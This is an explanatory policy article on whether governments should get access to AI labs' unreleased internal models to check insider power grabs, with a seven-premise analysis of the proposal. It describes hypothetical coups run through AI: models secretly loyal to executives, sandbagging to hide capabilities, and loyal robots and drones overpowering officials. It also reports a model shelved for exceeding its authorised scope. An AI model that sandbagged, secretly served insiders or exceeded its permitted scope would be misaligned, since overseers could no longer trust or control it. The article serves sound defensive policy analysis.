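# Government access to AI labs' best internal models as a check on insider power grabs

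## How people inside an AI lab could use models that nobody else has

Government access to AI labs' internal models is a proposed safeguard against a seizure of power by the people who run those labs. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models, and they usually use a new model themselves for months before releasing it to customers. An internal model is one that the lab that built it uses but has not released, and may never release. An insider is someone whose position in a lab gives them privileged use of its models, especially a senior executive. While a model stays internal, insiders can use abilities that ministries, courts, newspapers and competitors may all lack. The fear is that this could lead to an insider power grab, an attempt by one or a few insiders to take control of a state, or escape its control, by illegitimate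 means.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has voiced this worry himself. In January 2026 he published an essay that ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he pointed to their large data centres, their models, their expertise in using them and, in some cases, their daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported the following month, he said the concentration of power in a few companies had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident". Amodei is concerned that the companies' position would make a plot possible, though neither statement alleges one.

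### Internal models and what sets them apart

Some internal use is routine and desirable. The commentary *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the months a lab spends testing an unreleased model for safety, measuring its capabilities and refining it. The Apollo Research study *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

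Commercial motives can lengthen the time a lab keeps a model to itself. Stix and colleagues argue that AI researchers are a lab's scarcest labour, so a model that can do their work may be worth more to the company as a researcher than as a product. Releasing it would also give competitors the same tool. The start-up Safe Superintelligence is an extreme case. It plans a single product, a safe superintelligence, and will very likely keep anything it builds before then inside the company.

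By late 2026, danger had become another reason to keep models internal. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. Other accounts of the same reporting add that the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly far more capable than the public ones (Business Today, *'Stop training new models'*), and that both companies were debating whether to keep their strongest models for internal use or open them only for particular purposes (unwire.hk, *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出*, 2026). These accounts are anonymous, and the debate had not produced a formal decision. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" (IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly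 Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*). The remark was about controlling the model, but it also applies to power, because if a lab keeps using a model it judges too dangerous to release, only insiders have it.

Customers get a model that has been trained to refuse harmful requests and surrounded with filters. Lab staff can often use a helpful-only model, a version without the refusal training, because refusals get in the way of research. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how a lab can let an internal model read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, permissions it would never give a customer's model. Some staff may also be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's request, and could use it to redirect the model toward their own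 ends.

It is hard to establish what safeguards and permissions labs apply to their internal models. Stix and colleagues call their own comparison of internal and public safeguards speculative, and they found no public evidence about permissions. Access might extend to the whole company, to chosen teams, or only to the leadership, which could mean the chief executive alone.

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, says they should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself" (quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*). But such a rule works only as far as training has instilled it. A helpful-only model has not been trained to refuse requests, and insiders are the people best placed to obtain one.

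The most important internal use for the balance of power is work on the next model. Kwon and Casper cite Amodei's report that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code, and his remark that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". How a lab uses its internal model this year therefore affects which models everyone else can use later and when they get them.

### Three risk factors for an AI-enabled coup

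An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of state power by a small group that relies on advanced AI in place of human supporters. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI that can do those jobs would end that dependence.

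The coup argument published in April 2025 concerns AI far more capable than the systems of that time. Such AI would surpass top human experts, for the same amount of computing, in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and a lab could run millions of copies of it. Part of that gap has since closed. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents do software tasks, found in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 60 minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated the equivalent task length for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models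 made the ratings. Neither figure measures ability in political strategy or weapons design, on which much of the coup argument depends.

Forethought identifies three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. Singular loyalty means an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader or a small group. It can arise without a plot. In one scenario, a lab replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management argues that these would hurt productivity and overrules them. The system will then carry out unethical orders as long as they are lawful, which could include an order to plant a secret loyalty in the next model.

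A secret loyalty is a model's hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users. In 2025 it would have been very difficult to put one into a major model unnoticed, because the work needed a lot of skilled labour and the deceptions that researchers could train into a model were basic and easy to discover. Forethought expects the need for skilled human labour to disappear once AI systems do the development work, because an executive could then order the change without involving any colleagues. Each generation of models could pass the loyalty to the next, and an army or a ministry could eventually buy a model that had inherited it. Detection methods will also improve, and Forethought does not claim that secret loyalties will necessarily stay hidden. They may still go undetected if auditors have weaker AI than the people they are auditing, or too little access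 to the model's internals and training data.

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable models. Singular and secret loyalties are most dangerous once armies and governments depend on AI, but exclusive access is dangerous even if they do not. Many groups with the same capabilities can keep one another in check, but this check is missing when one executive alone commands vast numbers of superhuman AI planners, programmers and weapons researchers.

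The risk factors also strengthen one another. Exclusive access to the best research models would help an executive plant loyalties that nobody else can find. A secretly loyal model could also create exclusive access by performing well for the person it secretly serves and poorly for everyone else. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging. An insider could use it, for example during tests, to hide how capable the lab's AI is.

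### How access narrows

Forethought expects the best capabilities to end up with fewer labs, and with fewer people inside each lab.

Cost is the clearest reason that only a few labs can build the best models. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and data centres could cost hundreds of billions. Governments might reduce the number of labs further by merging development into one national project, which a US congressional commission has already urged.

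Faster progress could separate the labs more abruptly. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation. Suppose better algorithms make training three times as efficient every year, so efficiency after *t* years is 3^*t* times its starting level. One lab then uses an internal model to automate its research and raises the yearly factor from 3 to 9. It reaches its competitors' one-year level when 9^*t* = 3, which gives *t* = ½, or six months. After a year, its training is three times as efficient as theirs. The speed-up is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments. But it shows how a lab could pull away without buying more chips, and so without the construction that outsiders might notice.

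Forethought thinks a single dominant lab would make the danger much greater, but executives at any of several comparable companies could still exploit their position.

In 2025, many employees at a lab could use helpful-only models, and the public got a more restricted version some months later. Forethought gives two reasons to expect access within labs to narrow. First, as models become more dangerous, labs will limit which employees may use them, though a chief executive can demand an exemption on grounds of productivity or legal liability. Second, many researchers have access today because they need it for their work. If AI takes over the research, they will no longer need access, and the lab will lose a large group of people who might have noticed something wrong.

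Senior insiders also influence who gets inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model. This compute limits how many copies can work at once, so someone who can run a million copies has a large advantage over someone who can run only a hundred copies of the same model.

The narrowing of knowledge inside labs is still mostly a forecast. The reporting of November 2026 gives some evidence that it has not gone far, because more than two dozen people knew enough about the unreleased models to be alarmed and were willing to talk to a journalist. Such reporting would not be possible if only the chief executive and a few deputies understood a lab's best model.

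### Routes to power

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, by the count that Forethought uses. Mature democracies have largely escaped them, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. Forethought describes routes to a coup that get around that loyalty.

Three of them depend on armed forces having already deployed fully autonomous systems on a large scale. A flawed command structure could put those systems under one person's control. Secret loyalties in the systems could survive the military's vetting and give control to someone outside the chain of command. Or a group with far better cyber capabilities than anyone else could hack the systems, disabling some and taking over others. Control of a fraction of the forces might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

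Insiders could secretly build up a force even if the state's army used no AI. Raising a private army today takes many people and a long time, so somebody would notice. A company whose AI had automated both research and manufacturing might do it quickly and with hardly any human witnesses. AI could also help with strategy, propaganda and legal analysis in a conventional coup or in backsliding, in which a ruler removes the checks on his power from within the political system.

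These routes suit different plotters. A flawed command structure mainly helps heads of state and generals, who may also be plotters. Secret loyalties in models help whoever controls their training, and a hidden build-up helps whoever controls an automated company. Those two routes are therefore the most worrying when the potential plotters are lab executives.

Stix and colleagues add a slower path that might involve no plan. An executive and a few trusted researchers receive unrestricted use of the next model, perhaps out of a legitimate fear of leaks, and over time they start using it for their own purposes instead of the company's. Alternatively, a government comes to depend on one company's AI for critical strategic work, and the company gains political power as a result. All of these scenarios are hypothetical, and nobody has yet observed an attempt. The reasons to take them seriously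 are the mechanisms they describe and the record of past coups.

### Capability parity and working access

Forethought proposes, among other remedies, that labs share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties, including governments. The benefit to a government would depend on what it could do with the models. Working access means being able to use a model for one's own tasks at scale, as opposed to testing it or reading reports about it. A public institute that receives an internal model for two weeks of safety tests may learn a lot about it, but it cannot use the model to defend the state's networks or audit other AI systems.

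Capability parity, which means the government can do with AI what the lab's insiders can do, is more demanding than working access. A government with working access might still fall well short of parity because its version of the model refuses requests that the insiders' version accepts, or because the lab keeps most of the inference compute. Forethought notes that even where several parties can use a model, its full capabilities may be available only to those who can afford to run it at scale.

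## The argument for giving the government the same models, and its seven premises

The case for government access grew out of a broader proposal to spread AI capabilities among many parties, including governments. Between April 2025 and the summer of 2026, other writers asked labs to tell officials more, open internal models to outside researchers, or give the models to security agencies. They had different reasons, and none made the full argument that a government with a lab's own models could stop the lab's leaders from seizing power.

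### How the proposal developed

If rival groups with the same capabilities keep one another in check, as Forethought argues, that might seem a reason to release everything. But some capabilities, such as weapons design, are dangerous in many hands, so wider sharing lowers one risk and raises another. A coup is most likely when a single actor has a dangerous capability, while misuse by terrorists or hostile states becomes more likely as the capability spreads. Withholding it from everyone would work only if nobody could get around the safeguards, because anyone who did would then be its sole holder. Forethought strongly advises against leaving a dangerous capability with one actor, and its advice on who should get it depends on the capability:

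- Few people should have AI that can develop weapons, and several government bodies should supervise them. Private labs should not research weapons that could enable a coup unless the government is watching.
- Cyber capabilities should go first to the people who protect critical systems, especially in the labs and the armed forces, and only later to others. Several parties should monitor this work, because looking for a flaw in order to repair it is much like looking for a flaw in order to exploit it.
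- Employees and auditors should share the capabilities used in AI research, so that nobody can plant a secret loyalty too sophisticated for the others to find.
- Strategic capabilities should usually be public.

Forethought counts political planning, persuasion and forecasting as strategy, which it groups with the everyday work of lawyers, officials and campaign managers. If labs do not release these capabilities, Forethought wants trusted parties to have the same level of access as the head of state and the lab's executives. This is the closest Forethought comes to asking for capability parity, and it does not ask for the same in weapons or cyber. The trusted parties include the lab's board and many of its employees, auditors, regulators, legislators from several political parties, friendly foreign governments, journalists and academics. If a lab cannot share a capability even with them,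 they should at least be able to read the records of how people use it.

A much narrower proposal is to give the models only to the executive branch, meaning the head of government and the agencies under them. Forethought does not endorse this proposal, and names heads of state alongside lab executives as the people most likely to attempt a coup.

Stix and colleagues, also writing in April 2025, propose giving the government information instead of models. Before a lab starts using a powerful model internally, it would tell selected agencies what the model can do, what the safety tests found, and who may use it for what. The lab and the government would also prepare an emergency plan together. When the stakes are high, officials could examine the lab's decisions and veto some of them. In return, the government could offer the lab electricity, physical protection for its data centres or help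 during a security incident. These measures might give officials a reason to investigate a lab, but they would have no comparable AI to help them do so.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave a reason to distrust access for the executive branch alone. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects that when a lab first builds AGI, its leaders will keep it secret for some months and tell a few people in the White House. Even leaders who wanted power for themselves would have a motive to tell the White House. If an employee exposed the project to an uninformed president, the president might shut it down. A president who had already accepted that secrecy was keeping the technology out of Chinese hands would regard that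 employee as a traitor. The White House could then help discredit the employee, and would hesitate to consult independent experts because any of them might leak.

In this scenario, the insiders recruit their overseer by sharing the secret. Kokotajlo compares the secrecy to that of the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid the atomic bomb from Congress, partly for fear of losing their funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. He wants labs to report their best internal test results publicly and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. The researchers would mainly look for signs that a model had goals its makers did not intend, but he also expects that a small group would find it harder to take over a society that knew what the group had built.

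*Model access for third-parties*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, reported that by late June 2026 nobody outside the labs could buy the most powerful internal models at any price, which was a practical problem for safety researchers. The essay argues for "model access parity", meaning only a small gap between the models lab employees can use and those available to outside safety researchers and auditors. Parity would let these outsiders put billions of dollars' worth of AI labour into useful work. The essay mostly leaves governments out because they have other ways to put pressure on labs. Its author thinks government access might be good, but would worry if officials had much better access than the public.

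A comment on the essay adds that someone studying a model, unlike an ordinary user, may need to retrain it or look at its internal workings. A government that wanted to find a secret loyalty would need those permissions, which working access alone does not include.

### A national security case for the same access

The nearest thing to a proposal for working access is the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, written shortly after the end of June 2026. The institute is a think tank close to the Trump administration. It argues that federal agencies should know about "undisclosed models", its term for internal models, and should probably be able to use them too. It gives four reasons:

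1. Officials cannot prepare for capabilities they have never heard of. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has never released a model, and the institute says the government cannot see what the company is doing.
2. A foreign state could steal an internal model. If US agencies did not have that model, the thief would have better tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons than the agencies had for defence.
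3. An employee could misuse a model, for instance by attacking American infrastructure on China's orders. The institute bases this worry on its own research, which found that more than half of the researchers at top labs are foreign nationals. Its example of an attack is hypothetical.
4. Rules that name particular models soon go out of date. When the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, its order reportedly did not cover their successors.

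The institute then offers three policy options. The first is to extend a voluntary scheme, created by an executive order that June, under which agencies can test a model before the lab releases it. Labs would give agencies access to an internal model as soon as it matched or beat the lab's best existing model. The second is for the president to require this of the top labs. Agencies such as the National Security Agency and the Treasury could then use the models to strengthen defences before anyone else obtained similar capabilities.

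The third option is regular reporting, perhaps monthly, without government access to the models. Labs would report their test scores, the computing power they devote to internal models and any security weaknesses. The reports would go to several agencies, including CAISSI (then called CAISI), the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models.

All three options would be triggered when a model, at any stage of development, matched or beat the lab's previous best score on the government's classified cyber tests. Without this rule, a lab could avoid the scheme by altering a model slightly or claiming that it did not intend to release it.

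The first two options would do more to put internal models to use inside government than any proposal in the coup literature. But the insider the institute worries about is an employee serving a foreign power. It does not discuss a chief executive or president who wants power, and every agency it names as a recipient belongs to the executive branch. Its reasons therefore support early government access but do not show that such access would prevent a coup. Forethought and Kokotajlo do address coups, and both want many more recipients.

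### The seven premises

No single source sets out the whole argument, so the version below is a reconstruction. It combines Forethought's idea of mutual restraint with the proposal to give internal models to government agencies.

1. Advantage: lab insiders could seize power mainly because they have better models than anyone else.
2. Access: the government gets the same models as the insiders, as early and with as few restrictions, and the insiders cannot cut it off.
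3. Use: the government has the chips, the staff and the legal authority to put the models to work.
4. Trust: the models it receives do not secretly serve the insiders.
5. Defence: a government with equal capability can see an attempt coming or stop it.
6. Response: officials act in time, and insiders expect them to.
7. Recipient: the government does not abuse the models to seize power or entrench itself.

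If all seven premises hold, sharing the models with the government makes an insider power grab less likely to be attempted and less likely to succeed, without creating a comparable danger elsewhere.

The seven premises are not independent, since a government with enough skilled staff to run the models is also more likely to understand a warning and act on it. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent can therefore make the argument look weaker than it is. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true, this method would give a 0.9^7, or about 48%, chance that all seven were true. At 80% each, it would give about 21%. The premises can also be partly true. A government that gets a model two months late, or has half the chips it wants, might still catch some plots.

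The trust and recipient premises differ from the others because the policy can do harm if either fails. A government that defends itself with a model loyal to the insiders may be worse off than one with no such model. If officials use the models to take power, the policy has replaced one set of plotters with another. Partial success on the other premises would not make up for either failure.

### What detection, matching and deterrence each require

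A government could use the models against insiders in three ways. It could detect a plot, for example by examining the lab's models for secret loyalties or learning what the insiders' AI can do. It could match the insiders by using equally capable AI to block an attempt that is under way. It could also deter insiders from ever trying, because they would expect to fail or go to prison.

The first six premises matter to each of these in different ways:

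| Premise | Detection | Matching | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | Helpful but not essential | Essential | Essential if insiders fear defeat, less so if they fear arrest |
| Access | The insiders' exact model, with permission to study it | An equally capable model for as long as the crisis lasts | Access that insiders know they cannot end |
| Use | Skilled auditors and some computing power | Enough computing power to keep up with the insiders | Abilities that insiders know about |
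| Trust | At least one reliable tool for checking the others | Essential | Insiders who do not think they control the government's copy |
| Defence | The ability to see an attempt | The ability to stop it | Insiders who believe the government can do one or the other |
| Response | Officials who act on a warning | Officials who can approve countermeasures quickly | Insiders who expect officials to act |

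The recipient premise applies equally to all three, since a government could turn audits, defensive tools or threats of punishment against its political opponents.

Detection depends least on the government having models as capable as the insiders'. If a lab cut off access during a crisis, a government using the model to match the insiders would immediately lose its defence. Investigators would lose a tool, but the cut-off would be a strong sign that something was wrong. Secret loyalties in the models would also do less damage to detection, because part of the investigators' job is to find them, and an agency could use one lab's model to examine another's.

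Deterrence depends on what insiders believe, so it could fail even if the government were able to stop them. An agency that kept its access secret might be good at catching plotters, but it could not deter those who did not know about that access.

### Does the insiders' advantage come from their models?

The advantage premise comes first because giving the government the same models can cancel an advantage only if better models created it. Estimates of how far internal models are ahead of public ones vary. In April 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically passed between a capability first existing in a lab and the public hearing about it. The America First Policy Institute put the lead at about two months in early 2026. *Model access for third-parties* gives an expected lag of three to six months.

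At the current pace of progress, a few months' lead is probably not enough to take over a state, but it would matter far more if AI sharply accelerated AI research. The LessWrong essay illustrates this with forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model of how much AI speeds up software research. In June 2028, the best internal model is forecast to speed up research 2.8 times, and a model three months older about 2 times. By February 2029, the figures are 84 times and 9 times. Outsiders using models three months behind would therefore work at about 70% of the insiders' speed in the first case and 11% in the second. The essay says these forecasts probably overstate the gap, because outsiders will mostly work in areas where AI helps less than it does in software.

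Better models could give insiders a very large advantage. But insiders might also draw power from money, chips, systems already in use or political allies, and giving the government the same models would do less to counter those.

Money is the clearest example of an advantage that access to the same models may not offset. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research and then most other kinds of work, takes in trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make swarms of tiny drones, which attack key officials. By that point the government could have the same model and still lose, because it could use the model to help design drones but would not have the factories to make them.

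Stix and colleagues explain how a company might become that rich. It could copy its AI workers at will, run them day and night, and train them never to strike. A few such companies could outcompete human-run businesses in almost any industry, perhaps before regulators had finished investigating them. That wealth would originally come from having better models, so sharing the models early enough might prevent it. Sharing them with competitors would probably do more to block this route to power than sharing them with the government. Rival companies could use the models to compete for the same customers and hold down the first company's profits, whereas a security agency would not normally enter those markets.

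The side with more chips can have an advantage even when both sides have the same model, because it can run more copies. Forethought estimates that AI companies could run millions or even billions of copies by 2030, if AI by then uses computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. It also warns that a lab with a temporary lead in models could prolong that lead by buying more chips. The advantage premise can still hold if the government has enough chips of its own, which is part of the use premise. The proposal then becomes much more expensive, because the government would have to buy computing power on a large scale as well as obtain the models.

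Control of deployed systems is harder to fix afterwards. In another Forethought scenario, the fictional Nathan Reeves runs a national AI project, and AI that is secretly loyal to him ends up in the army's drones, tanks and communications. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House, and the generals cannot override them. Independent officials with models as good as his might have found the loyalty before the army bought the systems. Once the robots were in service, however, his power came from their obedience. To address this, Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers, and that autonomous weapons have an off-switch that works whether or not the AI cooperates.

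A lab's political ties may be the most awkward problem for the argument. If the president is already the insiders' partner, as Kokotajlo fears, the government has access but chooses not to use it against them. Giving the White House better models would then strengthen the plot. A lab could also use its influence more quietly, by lobbying for rules that hold back its competitors.

The advantage premise is therefore most plausible for plots that rely on AI's ability to think and write code, such as hacking military networks, planning a political campaign or hiding a loyalty in the next model. It becomes less plausible as insiders turn their lead in AI into factories, chips, control of machines or powerful allies. To use model access against them, the government probably needs to have it before they convert their lead in this way.

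### Whether a government could manage with less than parity

One reply to these doubts, which none of these writers sets out, is that the government might not need to match the insiders in AI. A state already has an army, police and courts. It can arrest executives, freeze their bank accounts and cut off electricity to their data centres, and most people accept its right to do so. The government would only have to survive an attempt by insiders, who would have to overcome all of this.

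Let *S* be the state's strength without advanced AI, *G* the strength that AI adds to the government, and *I* the strength that AI gives the insiders. If one scale could measure all three, the government would win when *S* + *G* > *I*. It would therefore need only *G* > *I* − *S*, which is less than parity (*G* = *I*). If *S* is large, a model that is several months old or refuses some requests might be good enough.

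The reply is strong while soldiers and police are human and labs depend on electricity that the state can shut off. It weakens as governments automate. If an army's robots secretly obey a lab executive, the state loses their strength and the executive gains it. The insiders' share of power could also grow very quickly. Forethought expects that a single lab's AI could one day do more military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in ten years.

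Force and law are also of little use until officials know there is a plot. A secret build-up of weapons would exploit this weakness, because the police cannot raid a factory they do not know about. Legitimacy can fail quickly too. Coups often succeed because people believe the plotters have already won, and insiders who had broken into military communications could spread that belief.

A government can therefore depend less on the labs' models by protecting the strength it already has. If it keeps humans in charge of its armed forces and buys AI from several suppliers, insiders have more to overcome, and the government can tolerate a larger gap between its models and the insiders'.

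## What the government would need to hold: model version, timing, permissions and computing power

To judge whether the government can tolerate a capability gap, we first need to know how large the gap would be, which depends on what "access to the same model" means. An agency might have last spring's version while the insiders use this autumn's. It might get the current version eight weeks after they do, or get it on time but with refusals and filters that theirs lacks. It might also have the same model but only enough chips to run a hundredth as many copies. Capability parity requires the right version, a short delay, equal permissions and enough inference compute, and falling far short on any one of these would prevent it.

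### Which version is the same model

A lab usually has more than one internal model. During training it periodically saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and it then trains variants for different purposes. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems can change almost continuously, because no customers need a stable version. A government that received one version in March might find that nobody at the lab was still using it by May.

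The best version may also be one that the lab never meant to release. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report describing an unreleased "Model 2", which is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that it trains and tests "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release" and that Model 2 was one of them. Officials with a right only to models planned for release would never have received Model 2. The America First Policy Institute's rule on test scores is meant to close that gap.

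*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) covers interviews in which 20 participants clearly addressed whether labs would release models that can do AI research. Half expected labs to keep these models internal, and 20% expected public release. The sample is small, but the finding matters because these models would help an insider most.

Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model's weights straight after training to reveal any later tampering. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the weights file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A government agency could use the same method to confirm that its copy of a model matched the lab's. Matching fingerprints would not prove that the lab had no better model elsewhere, so the agency would also need records of the lab's training runs and of how it used its chips.

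### How far ahead the insiders are

The America First Policy Institute gives no source or method for its two-month estimate of the insiders' lead. *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a similar number. Buck guesses that a job at a leading AI company would teach him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The median guess among the staff he asked was similar.

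Buck is measuring information that helps make AI safe, and he deliberately leaves out the benefit of being able to use the newest models, so his is not really a second estimate of the same thing. He also has in mind an ordinary technical employee, who he thinks closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. Chief executives are the insiders who matter most here. If the months scale in proportion, the chief executive's information lead over that outsider is under five months.

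Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a list of best guesses about the start of April, provides a better check on capability. It estimates that the best public models can complete tasks of a bit over one hour 80% of the time, and that the best internal models can do the same for tasks of a bit under two hours. If that means internal models could handle tasks 1.5 to 1.9 times as long, and task length doubles every four months, they were 2.3 to 3.7 months ahead. A lead of two months is therefore plausible but perhaps low, though all the available figures are based on judgement.

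The histories of particular models vary much more. Buck and Anders note that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the model that became o1 secret for ten months. OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, in December 2024 and released it four months later. In between, outsiders knew roughly what o3 could do but could not use it, so OpenAI's lead in knowing about the model was much shorter than its lead in using it. GPT-5 seems to have come out faster. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that outside testers had it for just three weeks, though OpenAI may have used it internally for longer.

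Anthropic staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The public learned of it by accident a month later, when Fortune (2026) told Anthropic that a draft announcement was in an unsecured, searchable data store. Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, but gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners because it feared that wider access would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers.

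OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At least a month earlier, an internal version had produced advances on ten open problems in mathematics and related fields, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was previewing the model's capabilities to the White House, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. The preview told officials something about the model but did not give them working access to it. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, may not come out at all. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved its October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

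Buck and Anders expect the insiders' lead to shrink in the near term because competition pushes labs to release ordinary products quickly. The America First Policy Institute thinks the gap between internal and public models is probably widening, because labs now release some models only to selected partners. Both could be right about different models. A government that waited for public release might be only weeks behind on most models but indefinitely behind on the ones most relevant to a power grab, the few that a lab considers too dangerous to sell.

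### What a delay costs

The cost of a delay depends on how quickly models improve. Let *L* be the delay and *D* the time in which the length of task that models can complete doubles. The insiders' model can then complete tasks longer than the government's by a factor of

*R* = 2^(*L*/*D*).

In METR's January 2026 figures, the length of task that AI models can do doubled every 89 days, or about three months. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute later put the doubling time at about four months. If the doubling time *D* is four months, a two-month delay gives a ratio *R* of 2^(2/4), or about 1.4, between the task lengths the insiders' and the government's models can handle. If the insiders' model can do a ten-hour task, the government's can do one of about seven hours.

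Another yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, estimated in a September 2026 data insight that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. The table applies both yardsticks, first at the current pace and then at three times that pace.

| Delay | Task length, current pace | Index points, current pace | Task length, triple pace | Index points, triple pace |
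|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 2.3 | 2.8 times | 7 |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4.7 | 8 times | 14 |
| 12 months | 8 times | 14 | 512 times | 42 |

Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That is more than the 4.7 points in the table, perhaps because models improve in jumps and a yearly average smooths them out. An agency that relied on open-weight models would be about six months behind insiders who were two months ahead of the public, and its models would manage tasks roughly a third as long as the insiders' models could.

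These calculations assume that the trend is steady and that delay is the government's only handicap. They are also based mostly on software tasks. A model that can do tasks twice as long is not twice as good at planning a coup or preventing one, and for many jobs both models would be good enough. But a small average gap can hide a large difference in one skill. If the newest model is the first that can break into a particular kind of military system, a government one version behind would not have that ability.

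The triple-speed columns show a scenario, and there is only modest evidence of movement towards it. Redwood Research estimated in April 2026 that AI had made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only one part of research, experiments also need computing power, and some progress comes from larger training runs. The America First Policy Institute cites a larger number from Anthropic, whose staff wrote eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as the average before 2025, but the amount of code is a poor measure of how much research gets done. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it saw signs of acceleration in its models' ability to automate research, while Epoch's index had climbed at a fairly steady rate since late 2024.

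The current trend already includes any speed-up labs have had so far, so a two-month delay would matter more only if progress accelerated further. If it did, a delivery schedule that had worked for years could become inadequate within months. An agreement with a lab would therefore be safer if it set a maximum capability gap, or required delivery on the day internal use began, instead of allowing a fixed delay in weeks.

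Averages also understate the danger because insiders can choose when to act. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every four months and the government receives each one two months later. The government would then have the latest model half the time. A plotter would act while the government was behind, preferably soon after a new model was ready. If delivery took four months or more, the government would never have the latest model.

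*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) offers some theoretical support for focusing on the capability gap. It models a lab's decision to release a new AI model as a game between a defender and an attacker. In this game, the gap between the two sides' models mattered much more than how advanced the models were. When both sides received the newest model together, the frequency of attacks was 0.34. When the defender had it first and the attacker was one generation behind, the frequency fell to 0.26, and the defender's score for overall welfare rose from -13.22 to -9.47.

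The numbers deserve little weight because the calibration relies partly on a panel of language models used in place of experts. The formal model also assumes that the defender has the head start. In an insider power grab, the potential attackers built the AI model, so the government can at best receive it at the same time they do.

### Permissions

Two people can use the same weights and get very different help. For example, Anthropic has public and restricted versions of one model. The America First Policy Institute describes the public version, Fable 5, as Mythos 5 with reduced capabilities in cyber, biology and AI research, among other areas. An agency trying to stop a plot would want help in those fields, so with Fable it would have a current model but less capable help than insiders who had Mythos.

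A model's refusals can block defensive work as well as attacks. If an agency tests a military network by asking a customer version to break into it, the model may refuse or help only with the harmless parts. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used helpful-only versions of Mythos Preview in a virology trial and in tests of how well the model could run influence operations, to learn what it could do without its safeguards. A government that tested only the customer version could underestimate what insiders were able to do, because the safeguards would affect the results.

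Tools make a similar difference. A model that can only answer questions might suggest ways into a network, while one that can also run code can try each of them on a replica and report which ones work. Redwood Research adds that AI agents perform best on large tasks when customised software divides up the work and lets them check their progress. If the lab handed over the weights without this software, the government would have to build its own, and until it did, its copy would perform worse than the same model inside the lab.

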